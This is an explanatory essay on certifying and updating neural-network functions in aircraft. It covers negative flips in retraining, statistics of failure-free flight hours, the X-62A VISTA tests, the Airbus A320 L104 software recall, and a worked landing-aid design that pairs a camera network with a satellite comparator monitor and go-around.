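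The right response to an anomaly depends on its cause. A loose connector needs a repair, and a monitor that trips in harmless glare may need a different threshold. If the network misreads one airport's runway in low sun, the operator can stop using it there at those hours, starting the same day. Retraining might remove the error, but it takes longer and creates the most new safety work.

Engineers should review any departure from the approved domain, even if nothing went wrong. Suppose a landing camera is approved for visibility of at least 3 km, and an aircraft lands successfully with it in 2 km visibility. The engineers should find out why the domain monitor did not reject the camera. One good landing in one kind of haze is not enough evidence to widen the domain.

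### Analysing and testing the change

A change to the weights can affect parts of the system that nobody has edited. Suppose engineers retrain a runway network to cope with fog, and a monitor checks whether each image resembles the training data. If the monitor still uses the old data, it will reject foggy images that the new network handles well. If engineers update the monitor, they have to assure it again, because the safety argument depends on it. They also have to recheck any switching threshold or list of known errors based on the old network. Hayes and Skogstad cite the Boeing 737 MAX losses as an example of what can happen when people underestimate the scale of a change and do not review it properly.

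Once engineers have used a recording for retraining, they can no longer use it as an independent test. They should assign each flight entirely to training or entirely to testing, because neighbouring images from one approach are nearly identical. If they split the images between the two sets, they would be testing the network on images that almost match its training data.

Repeated attempts weaken a test. Suppose an inadequate version of a model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a team submits 20 such versions and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The approver therefore needs to know how many versions failed before this one and should keep some test data that the developers never see.

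### Cases that used to work

Retraining can make a model better on average but still cause it to get some cases wrong that it used to get right, which are called negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is an old error that the new model corrects. The change in the error rate is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, so it doesn't show how large either rate is.

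For example, an old network misreads 2,000 of 100,000 test images and a new one misreads 1,000. The new network might have corrected 1,000 errors and introduced none. It might also have corrected 1,400 and introduced 400, which is a negative flip rate of 0.4%. The new network's error rate is 1% in both cases, but in the second, 40% of its errors are ones the old network did not make.

New errors can be more dangerous than old ones because crews may already know about the old errors, and the operator may have restricted the system's use where they occur. New errors can also be concentrated in one place. If 300 of the 400 new errors come from an airport that supplied 500 of the test images, the new network fails on at least 60% of that airport's images, even though average accuracy across all airports has improved.

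Adding data doesn't prevent negative flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that the obvious way to update a model, training the same starting network again on the old and new data together, improves overall performance but leads to a high negative flip rate. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) uses the same measure to compare a model with a successor that had more training data. Changing the network's architecture can also cause negative flips, even if the data stay the same, according to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024). That paper also describes a second kind of regression that an ordinary accuracy test would not detect, in which the new model still classifies an image correctly but has become easier to fool with a slightly altered copy.

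*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in extreme cases negative flips also affect images that the model classifies with high confidence, so checking only borderline images could miss some of them. Negative flips are most likely when the new model has to recognise additional categories, so an update that teaches a runway network to recognise helipads as well would need particular care.

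These papers study classifiers built for other purposes, and the rate for an aircraft function could be much higher or lower, so developers have to measure it for each update. If the output is a number, such as the distance from the centreline, they can set a tolerance and count the cases that were within it before the update and are now outside it. With a tolerance of 2 metres, an error that grows from 1.5 to 2.5 metres is a negative flip, even if the average error across all images has fallen.

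The comparison takes fairly little work. Engineers can run both versions on every stored image and inspect only the images on which their outputs differ. They can find these images without knowing the right answers in advance. In the example with 400 new errors, they would inspect about 1,800 images instead of 100,000.

Refusing every update that introduces a negative flip, an error the old model did not make, would block most updates, including ones that make flying safer overall. A more practical rule is to allow no negative flips on a protected list, such as past incidents and difficult airports, and to limit their number elsewhere. Developers can also mix the old and new weights to try to keep most of the improvement with fewer negative flips. If a weight was 0.2 in the old network and 0.6 in the new one, an equal mix gives 0.4. The mixture is a third network and needs its own tests.

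### What failure-free hours show

Stored images can test a network's accuracy, but engineers also want to know how often the whole system fails in flight. If it fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of no failures in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails, on average, less than about three times per 1,000 hours. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour by testing alone, they would need about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours.

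| Failure class | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

The last figure is three times Bloomfield and Rushby's billion hours because it is based on a higher confidence level. If the true rate were exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, a billion hours would still pass without a failure 37% of the time, so a billion hours without a failure would give only 63% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹.

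A single failure raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of test hours, so the test needs 58% more hours to support the same claim. Retraining the model in response to the failure is a much greater setback, because the new version has no test hours. Suppose a team flies ten successive versions for 300 hours each without a failure. The bound is one failure in 100 hours (3/300) if the team counts only the latest version's hours, and one in 1,000 hours (3/3,000) if it counts the hours of all ten. Adding the hours assumes that no version was worse than the ones before it.

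### Carrying evidence to the next version

Redoing the whole safety analysis after every update would be wasteful, and the FAA wants assurance methods to include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for revisions. Some types of evidence can be reused for a new version more than others.

| Evidence from the old version | Use for the new version |
|---|---|
| Verification of the code, compiler and computer | Still valid if only the weights have changed |
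| Assurance of the monitor and backup | Still valid if they and their assumptions have not changed |
| Labelled test images | Reusable, except for those used in retraining, but engineers must run the tests again |
| Proofs about the network | Not valid, because they treat the old weights as constants |
| Failure-free flight hours | Disputed |

The argument for counting old flight hours is that a retrained network usually behaves much like its predecessor. If two versions give almost the same answers on a million stored images, treating the second as completely unknown seems excessive. However, failures are rare, and the few inputs on which the versions differ may be the ones that cause them. The specialist who told Hayes and Skogstad that any round of training could create new hazards was making this argument against counting old hours.

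A rough calculation shows how much the old hours are worth. Suppose the old version flew 10,000 hours without a failure, so its rate is probably no higher than 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Engineers are 90% confident that the update did no harm, but if it did, the new version might fail once in ten hours. The chance of failure in the first hour is then up to

0.9 × 0.0003 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0103.

About 97% of this comes from the possibility that the update did harm. Another 10,000 hours on the old version would hardly change the result. To reduce that part to 0.0003, the engineers would have to be 99.7% confident that the update did no harm. The sceptics are therefore closer to the truth about old flight hours, which are useful mainly to people who already have very strong evidence that the update is harmless. That evidence has to come from analysing and testing the change.

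Recordings from old flights are more useful than the number of hours flown alone, because engineers can replay them through the new version. Replay works well for a network that only estimates something, such as a helicopter's weight, but less well for one that steers. If the new version would have turned left where the old one went straight, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the aircraft would have encountered. Engineers then need a simulator to generate the rest of the flight, and any errors in the simulator make the test less reliable.

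An update can also make the system less safe even if the monitor is unchanged. Suppose the monitor misses one dangerous situation in 1,000, and the old model caused such a situation once in 100 hours. Together they failed about once in 100,000 hours. If the new model causes one every ten hours, they fail about once in 10,000 hours. After each update, engineers therefore need to measure again how often the model needs the monitor to intervene.

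### The X-62A

The US Air Force relied heavily on unchanged safeguards when it tested learned controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified for research. In December 2022, the Air Force and DARPA began flying it with machine-learning agents, programs trained to control a fighter in combat. In September 2023, one of them fought a mock dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* dates the 21 flights to between December 2022 and September 2023, or about one every two weeks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights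 Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* instead places all 21 before the dogfights. ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy* (2023) describes an upgrade to the aircraft that was meant to allow quick software changes and more frequent flights.

None of these accounts states whether the agents were frozen in flight, but the details suggest that they were. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents learned by running "billions" of simulations, so they would have learned little more from an hour of flight. Pilots also switched between agents during a flight to compare them, and the comparison would be harder to interpret if the agents kept changing. Kohler's description of the software as "non-deterministic" doesn't rule out frozen agents, because a frozen network can be non-deterministic too.

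The team loaded new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off, so a frozen model may not be the one that was on board at take-off. Loading a model in flight is reasonable for a test aircraft with other protection, but the crew then has to confirm the model's version and integrity while flying.

Col. James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said that the team moved from simulation to live flights only when simulations showed that an agent was routinely safe. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the developers added these before the first flight. The Defense Department's summary, quoted by DefenseScoop, says the team tested whether agents complied with requirements on the flight envelope, collision avoidance and combat training rules. It says the team did this before formal verification methods for such software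 were available. In the air, the team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. AFRL describes a longer sequence that starts with digital tests, continues with X-62A flights to explore new behaviour and ends with final validation on uncrewed aircraft.

These steps filtered out bad agents, but the main protection was the aircraft's "safety trips", which the team did not change. The Air Current reports that the trips date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every AI flight test was rated low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

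This is the Simplex approach with a human pilot as part of the backup. The trips stayed the same while the agents changed, so the evidence about the trips remained valid. The team did not have to show that each version of an agent was safe by itself, which would have been impossible at that pace.

The flights are much weaker evidence of the agents' reliability. Pilots reportedly never had to take control from an agent during the preliminary flights or use the safety switch during the dogfights. With no takeovers in 21 flights, the 95% upper bound on the takeover rate is about 13% per flight, assuming that the software was equally reliable on every flight. For a version that flew only once, the bound is 95%. Kohler also gives no count of automatic trips, which are different from takeovers by the pilot.

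Limits on one aircraft's movements do not necessarily keep it away from another aircraft. Kohler reports that the two fighters came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, which left a safety pilot very little time to notice a mistake. The team's separate collision-avoidance tests and gradual build-up were therefore also important.

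The X-62A still flies with test pilots on board who can disengage the agent if necessary, as The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes. An airliner could have automatic limits similar to the X-62A's, but its certification could not depend on a test pilot who expects the software to go wrong.

### The Airbus A320 recall

Updates can introduce hazards in conventional software too. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a preliminary notice from BEA, the French accident investigation agency, says the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only 100 feet, but 22 people were injured, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that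 preceded software grounding*.

Airbus traced a possible cause to the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which moves the control surfaces for pitch and roll. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), a 28 November alert to airlines, says that one type of this computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same type did not have the problem. Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight.

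L104 was supposed to make the aircraft safer. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes it in its headline as designed to protect against in-flight loss of control. Airbus lists the installation of L104 under a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard".

Radiation can change a bit in a computer's memory or processor whatever software is running, but the software can determine whether the changed bit does any harm. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains that the main protection is redundancy, since a particle normally affects only one channel. Software can add protection. In the Airbus A380 landing gear system, which Daniels worked on, the program kept three copies of critical data and could restore a corrupted copy from the other two. He suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked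 enough protection of its own. He presents this as a guess because the American investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July 2026 to replace its emergency directive of November 2025, calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue incident. Airbus and EASA support the claim that L104 introduced a hazard absent from earlier versions, but EASA has not concluded that it caused the incident.

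If Daniels is right, repeating the old functional tests on L104 would not have revealed the problem, because the program would have given correct results until a bit changed. Engineers would have had to corrupt the data deliberately and watch the response. A retrained network may likewise give better answers in normal operation but react worse to a memory fault, so engineers should also repeat fault tests for each version.

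The recall also shows the value of keeping an older version ready. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that around 6,000 aircraft were affected and that the software fix took a few hours at most, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 American aircraft, of which about 550 might need the modification, and estimates three hours of work for each. If Airbus had needed to write and certify a new version first, the aircraft could have been out of service for much longer.

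Returning to an old version has drawbacks. It removes the update's improvements, and EASA also required airlines to amend the affected aircraft's flight manuals. For a learned function, restoring the old weights also brings back their errors, so operators would have to reinstate any restrictions they had lifted after the update. They would also need the matching monitor settings, because a monitor adjusted for the new network may not suit the old one.

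### How often a model can change

The FAA acknowledges that having to assure each update limits how often developers can release one. Suppose a function needs 3,000 failure-free hours of flight testing, and the developer has five test aircraft that each fly four hours a day. The tests take 150 days, so the developer can release about two versions a year, even if analysis and approval take no extra time.

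Developers can respond by putting many changes into each release. This spreads the work over more changes, but known errors stay in service longer and it is harder to tell which change caused a new error. Smaller updates are easier to analyse but need more approvals. Assuring the monitor and backup to a high level and relying less on the network can shorten the work for each update, as it did on the X-62A.

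One specialist told Hayes and Skogstad that manufacturers may spend five years researching, testing and qualifying a component, then avoid changing it unless something goes seriously wrong. The specialist feared that AI developers would keep releasing new versions before anyone had assessed how the last one performed in service. Other regulators in the study also described this pressure, which is a strong argument for a minimum period in service between versions, except for urgent safety corrections.

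Fleets in service can provide evidence much faster than test aircraft. If 6,000 aircraft each fly eight hours a day, they accumulate a million hours in three weeks. A fault that occurs once in a million hours would probably appear within a couple of months, but one that occurs once in a billion hours would take 57 years on average. Because passengers are exposed to any faults that appear in service, monitoring can supplement the assurance of a new version but not replace it. Releasing an update to a few aircraft first would expose fewer passengers, but it would also slow the collection of evidence.

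### Monitoring in service

The FAA includes in-service monitoring of learned systems in the aircraft's continued operational safety programme. Data from service can reveal deficiencies quickly and help the developer decide how urgently to correct them. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), EASA's learning assurance must also continue through operational monitoring after the system enters service.

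One purpose of the analysis is to detect drift by comparing data from service with a baseline from training. Engineers often cannot measure the network's error directly, because nobody labels the images from an ordinary flight. They can instead track how often the monitor rejects the network's output, how far that output differs from a radio receiver's, or how often the aircraft leaves the operational design domain.

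Suppose the monitor normally rejects the camera on one approach in 100, so engineers expect ten rejections in a month with 1,000 approaches. Without any real change, the chance of 18 or more is about 1.4%, so finding 18 would seem to justify an investigation if this were the only quantity they tracked. If they track 50 independent quantities in the same way, at least one will look this unusual in about half of all months, even if nothing has changed. They can reduce these false alarms by setting stricter limits or waiting for a second bad month, but both make them slower to notice a real problem.

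A fleet-wide total can also hide a local change. If new approach lights at one small airport double the rejection rate there from 1% to 2%, and the airport accounts for 50 of the month's 1,000 approaches, the expected total rises only from 10 to 10.5. Engineers have to group the data by airport, weather and software version to find such changes, although each group then has fewer flights.

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for the operating phase remains vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. Before the first flight, a manufacturer therefore has to agree with its regulator on which changes in these counts will trigger an investigation, a restriction or a return to the previous version.

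## A landing aid that combines the safeguards

A landing aid for small aircraft can combine all the safeguards. A frozen neural network finds the runway in camera images and calculates the aircraft's position relative to it. A satellite receiver supplies a second position, a monitor compares the two, and the aircraft goes around if they disagree. This design is a worked example, except for the camera part, which the Swiss company Daedalean built and studied with EASA and then with the FAA.

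### Daedalean's camera system

Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe the system, which their company developed, in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. A camera takes six images a second. One neural network finds the runway, and conventional software tracks it from image to image. The system then cuts out a 128-by-128-pixel square around the runway, and a second network reduces the square to six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its edges. Conventional software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation. A filter smooths the results and calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct path.

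A single camera cannot distinguish a narrow runway from a wide one farther away, so the software looks up the runway's width in a database. If the database gives 38 m for a runway that is 40 m wide, every distance comes out 5% too short. At 2,000 m from the runway on a 3-degree path, the system would report a distance of 1,900 m and a height of 100 m instead of 105 m, though the angle of the path would still be right.

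The operational design domain covers daylight approaches to paved runways with visible markings, in visibility of at least 4 km and with the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon. The system guides the aircraft from 2 nautical miles to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m) before the runway. On a 3-degree path, the aircraft is about 30 m up at that point. If it responds like the airliner in the earlier go-around example, a light aircraft flying at 36 m/s loses less than 6 m before it starts to climb, so it can still go around safely when the camera guidance ends.

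*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps of the "W-shaped" development process that came from the studies with EASA. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. The W adds a second dip for the learning process. Developers collect and label data, choose a type of network and the measures of performance, train the network, and test it on images they kept out of training. They then convert the network for the onboard computer and test the converted version. Finally, independent reviewers confirm that the developers used the data properly. For the landing system, EASA notes that nobody labelled the test images until the test phase, so the developers could not have trained on them by mistake.

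### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, the team flew the system in a Cessna 182 with FAA staff on board. The network stayed frozen during both flights, which included 18 approaches, some to runways that were not in its training data.

On the first approach, the system began guiding the aircraft 1.9 nautical miles out. For most of the approach, its path stayed within 0.3 degrees of the one the satellite receiver gave. The team had no reference more precise than the receiver, so it could not always tell whether the system or the receiver had caused a small difference.

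The flights also produced several failures, and a comparison with a satellite position would have helped with only some of them.

| Event | Cause | What a comparison would add |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance on two of four approaches to an unfamiliar runway | A parallel runway came into view first | Little; the system had already withheld guidance because its uncertainty was high |
| System briefly tracked a river in cruise | Two bridges looked like the ends of a runway | The receiver and database show no runway there |
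| Distance and height slightly too low | Wrong runway width in the database | The distances disagree, although the angles match |
| Runway lost for a few seconds in sharp turns | A slow computer searched for it only every 1.4 seconds | Nothing until tracking resumes |
| No guidance on the last landing, in low light | The network did not find the runway | Nothing; conditions were outside the domain |

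A monitor that compared only the angles the pilot follows would have missed the width error, so the monitor has to compare distances as well.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. This seems fair for a prototype, but the flights did not test its monitor. The team had switched off the component that detects unfamiliar images because it was unfinished. The 18 approaches were also too few to show that dangerous errors are rare. Even if none of them counts as dangerously wrong, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such errors is about 15% per approach.

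### Adding the receiver, the monitor and the go-around

In the combined design, the receiver calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway from satellite signals and surveyed runway coordinates. The monitor compares this with the position estimated from the camera until the aircraft is 0.3 nautical miles from the runway. If the two positions differ by more than a set limit, or if either is missing, the aircraft climbs away. Otherwise the approach continues, and a pilot or another system completes the landing.

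The FAA project was partly meant to find out whether a camera could replace satellite navigation during jamming or an outage. This arrangement gives up that benefit, because if the monitor requires both sources to agree, the landing aid stops working whenever the satellite receiver does. A third source, such as the radio beams of an instrument landing system, would solve this, but Daedalean designed the camera for runways that have no such equipment.

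As with any comparator, the limit trades missed errors against false alarms. Suppose that on a normal approach the camera's sideways error has a standard deviation of 3 m and the receiver's has one of 4 m. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of 5 m. With a limit of 13 m, about 1% of normal approaches trigger a false alarm. Now suppose the camera is wrong by 25 m, enough to put the aircraft off any of the runways used in Florida. The monitor misses this error about 1% of the time, when the ordinary errors happen to cancel out part of it. (The figures assume bell-shaped errors and one comparison per approach.)

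The limit would have to be about 1.2 m to miss only one 25 m error in a million, and at that limit four out of five normal approaches would end in a go-around. Better sensors would help much more than a tighter limit.

### Missed errors and abandoned landings

Suppose the network gives dangerously wrong guidance once in 1,000 approaches. The monitor misses 1% of those errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other approaches. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Daedalean's system. The rate of undetected dangerous guidance is then

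10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per approach.

| Outcome | Illustrative number in 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|
| Good guidance, approach continues | 98,901 |
| Good guidance, unnecessary go-around | 999 |
| Dangerous guidance, go-around | 99 |
| Dangerous guidance, approach continues | 1 |

If each flight lasts an hour and includes one approach, the result just meets the FAA's limit for major failure conditions. If a pilot practised six approaches an hour, the rate would be six times that limit. Meeting the limit for catastrophic conditions, 10⁻⁹, would require a monitor that misses only one error in a million.

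Nobody could demonstrate that with the network's own errors. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the developers would have to observe about three million errors with none missed, which would take three billion approaches at one error per 1,000 approaches. Even the 1% figure would take about 300 errors, or 300,000 approaches. Engineers can test much faster by adding artificial errors to the camera's output. This works better for a comparator than for a monitor that examines images, because the comparator responds only to the size of the disagreement. But artificial errors don't show how often the receiver and the network will be wrong at the same time.

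False alarms cause about ten of every 11 go-arounds in the example, and pilots who notice this may start to distrust the alarm. Each go-around also carries some risk. If one in 100,000 ended in an accident, the false alarms alone would cause 10⁻⁷ accidents per approach, a hundred times the 10⁻⁹ target. At that rate, even a monitor that missed nothing would not make this design good enough for a catastrophic failure condition.

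If false alarms were unrelated, the chance of two in a row would be one in 10,000. But glare or a jammed receiver may well last longer than the few minutes the aircraft needs to come round again. The aircraft therefore needs enough fuel to reach another runway, and the crew needs a rule about when to stop trying.

### A cause that defeats both sources

The calculation assumes that the receiver is right when the network is wrong. Suppose instead that 1% of the network's dangerous errors have a cause that misleads the receiver in the same way. The monitor misses all of those, as well as 1% of the rest:

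10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach.

This only doubles the rate, because the monitor was already missing as many errors for other reasons. With a better monitor, the common cause accounts for most of the rate, as it does with redundant channels.

| Share of other errors the monitor misses | No common cause | 0.1% of errors have a common cause | 1% of errors have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
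| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |

All entries are illustrative rates of undetected dangerous guidance per approach. In the right-hand column, a monitor 10,000 times better only halves the rate.

Such a cause could enter Daedalean's prototype through runway selection, because the system used the satellite position to help select the runway before each landing. For example, an aircraft might be due to land on the right-hand of two parallel runways 200 m apart but be heading for the left-hand one, while its satellite receiver gives a position 200 m too far to the right. That position puts the correct runway straight ahead, so the camera software searches there and locks on to the left-hand runway. Both sources then place the aircraft on the centreline, and the monitor accepts the approach to the wrong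 runway.

The designers could break this link by having the pilot confirm the runway on the display, as Daedalean planned for the production version. The pilot would have to compare the display with the view outside, because a pilot who trusts the receiver might also confirm the wrong runway.

Other database errors are less dangerous. Once the camera has locked on to a runway, a wrong width distorts only the camera's position estimate and wrong coordinates distort only the receiver's, so the monitor can detect either error. The training data also kept the two sources independent. According to EASA, people labelled the images by marking the four corners of the runway in each one. If the developers had calculated the labels from recorded satellite positions, the network might have learned the receiver's errors.

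### Dividing the assurance levels

Engineers can develop one part of a system less strictly if other parts protect the aircraft from its errors. Fenn and colleagues describe the usual division for conventional software. If the function as a whole needs level A, the monitor and the backup keep level A, and the complex function they protect can drop to level C. Applied to the landing aid, this gives:

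| Part | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera networks | C | The monitor and go-around protect against their errors |
| Monitor and switch | A | They decide whether the aircraft follows the guidance |
| Satellite receiver | A | A wrong position could hide an error in the network |
| Go-around guidance | A | The aircraft depends on it after every alarm |

This division keeps the network at level C, the highest level the forthcoming industry standard covers, while the conventional parts must meet the stricter requirements.

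Whether the landing aid needs level A depends on its job. Balduzzi and colleagues considered a version that only advises a pilot in daylight. They classed undetected wrong guidance as major, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the path, and loss of guidance as minor. EASA used the same landing aid as a worked example and said it could contribute to failures up to hazardous. A major failure calls for level C and a hazardous one for level B, where EASA does not intend to accept machine learning at first. Under EASA's classification, even the advisory version would probably need a monitor or other protection before its network could drop to level C. A version connected to an autopilot could have more severe failures.

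The division also depends on where engineers draw the boundary around the learned function. Fenn and colleagues warn against placing the monitor inside that boundary, where it could share the software that prepares the network's inputs. If a monitor used the square that Daedalean's software cuts out of each image, that software would have to meet level A too. The comparator avoids this problem because it uses only the finished positions.

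### Three conditions for the lower level

For a learned function protected by a level A monitor and backup, Fenn and colleagues derive three conditions from current assurance practice:

- Developers must assure the learned function to at least level C, and may take credit for the protection only once.
- The monitor must correctly detect all of the learned function's failure conditions, in all operating conditions.
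- No failure of the learned function may make the monitor fail.

They think separating the components could, at least in principle, satisfy the condition about monitor failure, but they are not sure the other two conditions are feasible for learned functions.

The rule about credit prevents double counting. If engineers have already lowered the whole landing aid from level A to level C because the aircraft carries another landing system, they cannot use the network's monitor to justify lowering the network's level again. Reviewers can check this on a diagram of the design, which is much easier than showing that a network has reached level C.

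The requirement to detect every failure is the hardest for this design to meet. A comparator helps because its designers do not have to foresee how the network will go wrong, but in the example it misses 1% of dangerous errors, which breaks the requirement. On a wider runway, where only errors of 40 m or more were dangerous, the same comparator would miss about three in 100 million, if the bell-shaped curve still described such rare cases. It often doesn't, and testing could not show whether it does here. The requirement also applies when the receiver is jammed, so the monitor has to treat a missing position as a failure, not as agreement.

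The condition about monitor failure requires careful code as well as separate computers and power supplies. When a calculation breaks down, for example by dividing zero by zero, the computer stores a special value that means "not a number". Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, any test of whether this value is larger or smaller than another number gives "false". A monitor that rejects a position when the difference is greater than 13 m will therefore let a broken output from the network through. The monitor will catch that output if it instead accepts a position only when the difference is at most 13 m.

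### Whether a neural network can have a failure rate

The figure of one dangerous error in 1,000 approaches was an assumption, and safety engineers disagree about whether anyone can establish such a figure for a neural network. After its first study with EASA, Daedalean claimed that its quantitative analysis had shown that guarantees for neural networks were feasible (AIN, 2020). EASA was more cautious when it announced the report, saying that the project had worked with certain assumptions and one specific use case. Fenn and colleagues criticise the study's method, which is unpublished. The full report had 135 pages, according to Cima and colleagues, and the public version had 104.

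Because the method is withheld, outsiders can't check which assumptions the result needs, though the claim may still be true. Daedalean has since become more open, and the 2021 report for the FAA analyzes how the network's errors are distributed and how long they last. An appendix added to the second EASA study in 2024 deals with graphics processors and doesn't supply the missing method.

The effect of the network's errors depends on how long they last. At 36 m/s, Daedalean's system processes about 525 images while it guides the aircraft. Suppose the network misreads one image in 1,000. If the errors are unrelated, about 41% of approaches include at least one, but nearly all of the errors affect a single image and the filter can smooth them out. If each error lasts for a whole approach, one approach in 1,000 is affected, but its guidance is wrong throughout. The error rate per image is the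 same in both cases, so it cannot serve as a failure rate for the landing aid.

The rate also depends on where the aircraft flies. Suppose the network gives dangerous guidance on one approach in 10,000 in ordinary light and one in 100 when the sun is low. If 2% of approaches are in low sun, the average is about three in 10,000. For an operator that uses the same network but flies 30% of its approaches in low sun, the average is about three in 1,000, ten times as high.

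Developers can therefore give a failure rate for a frozen network if they state what they are counting and in what mix of conditions. A modest rate is also practical to test, since about 3,000 independent approaches without a dangerous error would support a claim of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The combined design needs only this modest rate from the network, but the harder task is then to show that the monitor works and that the receiver is independent.

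### What EASA accepts when assurance is incomplete

EASA expects that developers will sometimes be unable to explain a network fully or meet every objective of learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper allows them to cover the remaining risk with "safety risk mitigation", an extra layer of protection around the model. The main example is an output monitor with a traditional backup, as in runtime assurance. Where it makes sense, users may also have a switch to turn the function off so that wrong outputs don't distract them. For the more distant future, EASA mentions licensing AI systems, somewhat as authorities license people.

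Developers decide whether they need this layer after planning the rest of the assurance work. They consider how much of that work they can complete, any in-service experience, how much authority the system has and how critical its function is. If they add the layer, it becomes part of the safety assessment, which may require it to be independent of the model.

EASA lets the extra layer make up for gaps in learning assurance and in explaining the model, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or the ethical assessment. For example, a developer adding a monitor must first work out what happens when the camera picks the wrong parallel runway, because that analysis determines what the monitor has to detect.

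In its worked example of Daedalean's landing aid, EASA identified no need for such a layer. It considered that the developers could fully meet all the objectives for a system that only gives a pilot extra information. EASA was judging what a finished product could achieve, since the studies did not include a complete set of requirements and the flight tests used uncertified hardware. The system would still switch off its guidance when an image looked unfamiliar or the system's uncertainty was high, but EASA counts this as part of the design, not as extra mitigation.

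The case for an independent receiver and a go-around is much stronger if the camera steers the aircraft through an autopilot. EASA says this would mean considering more severe failures and putting the system in a higher category of AI, both of which make extra mitigation more likely to be needed.
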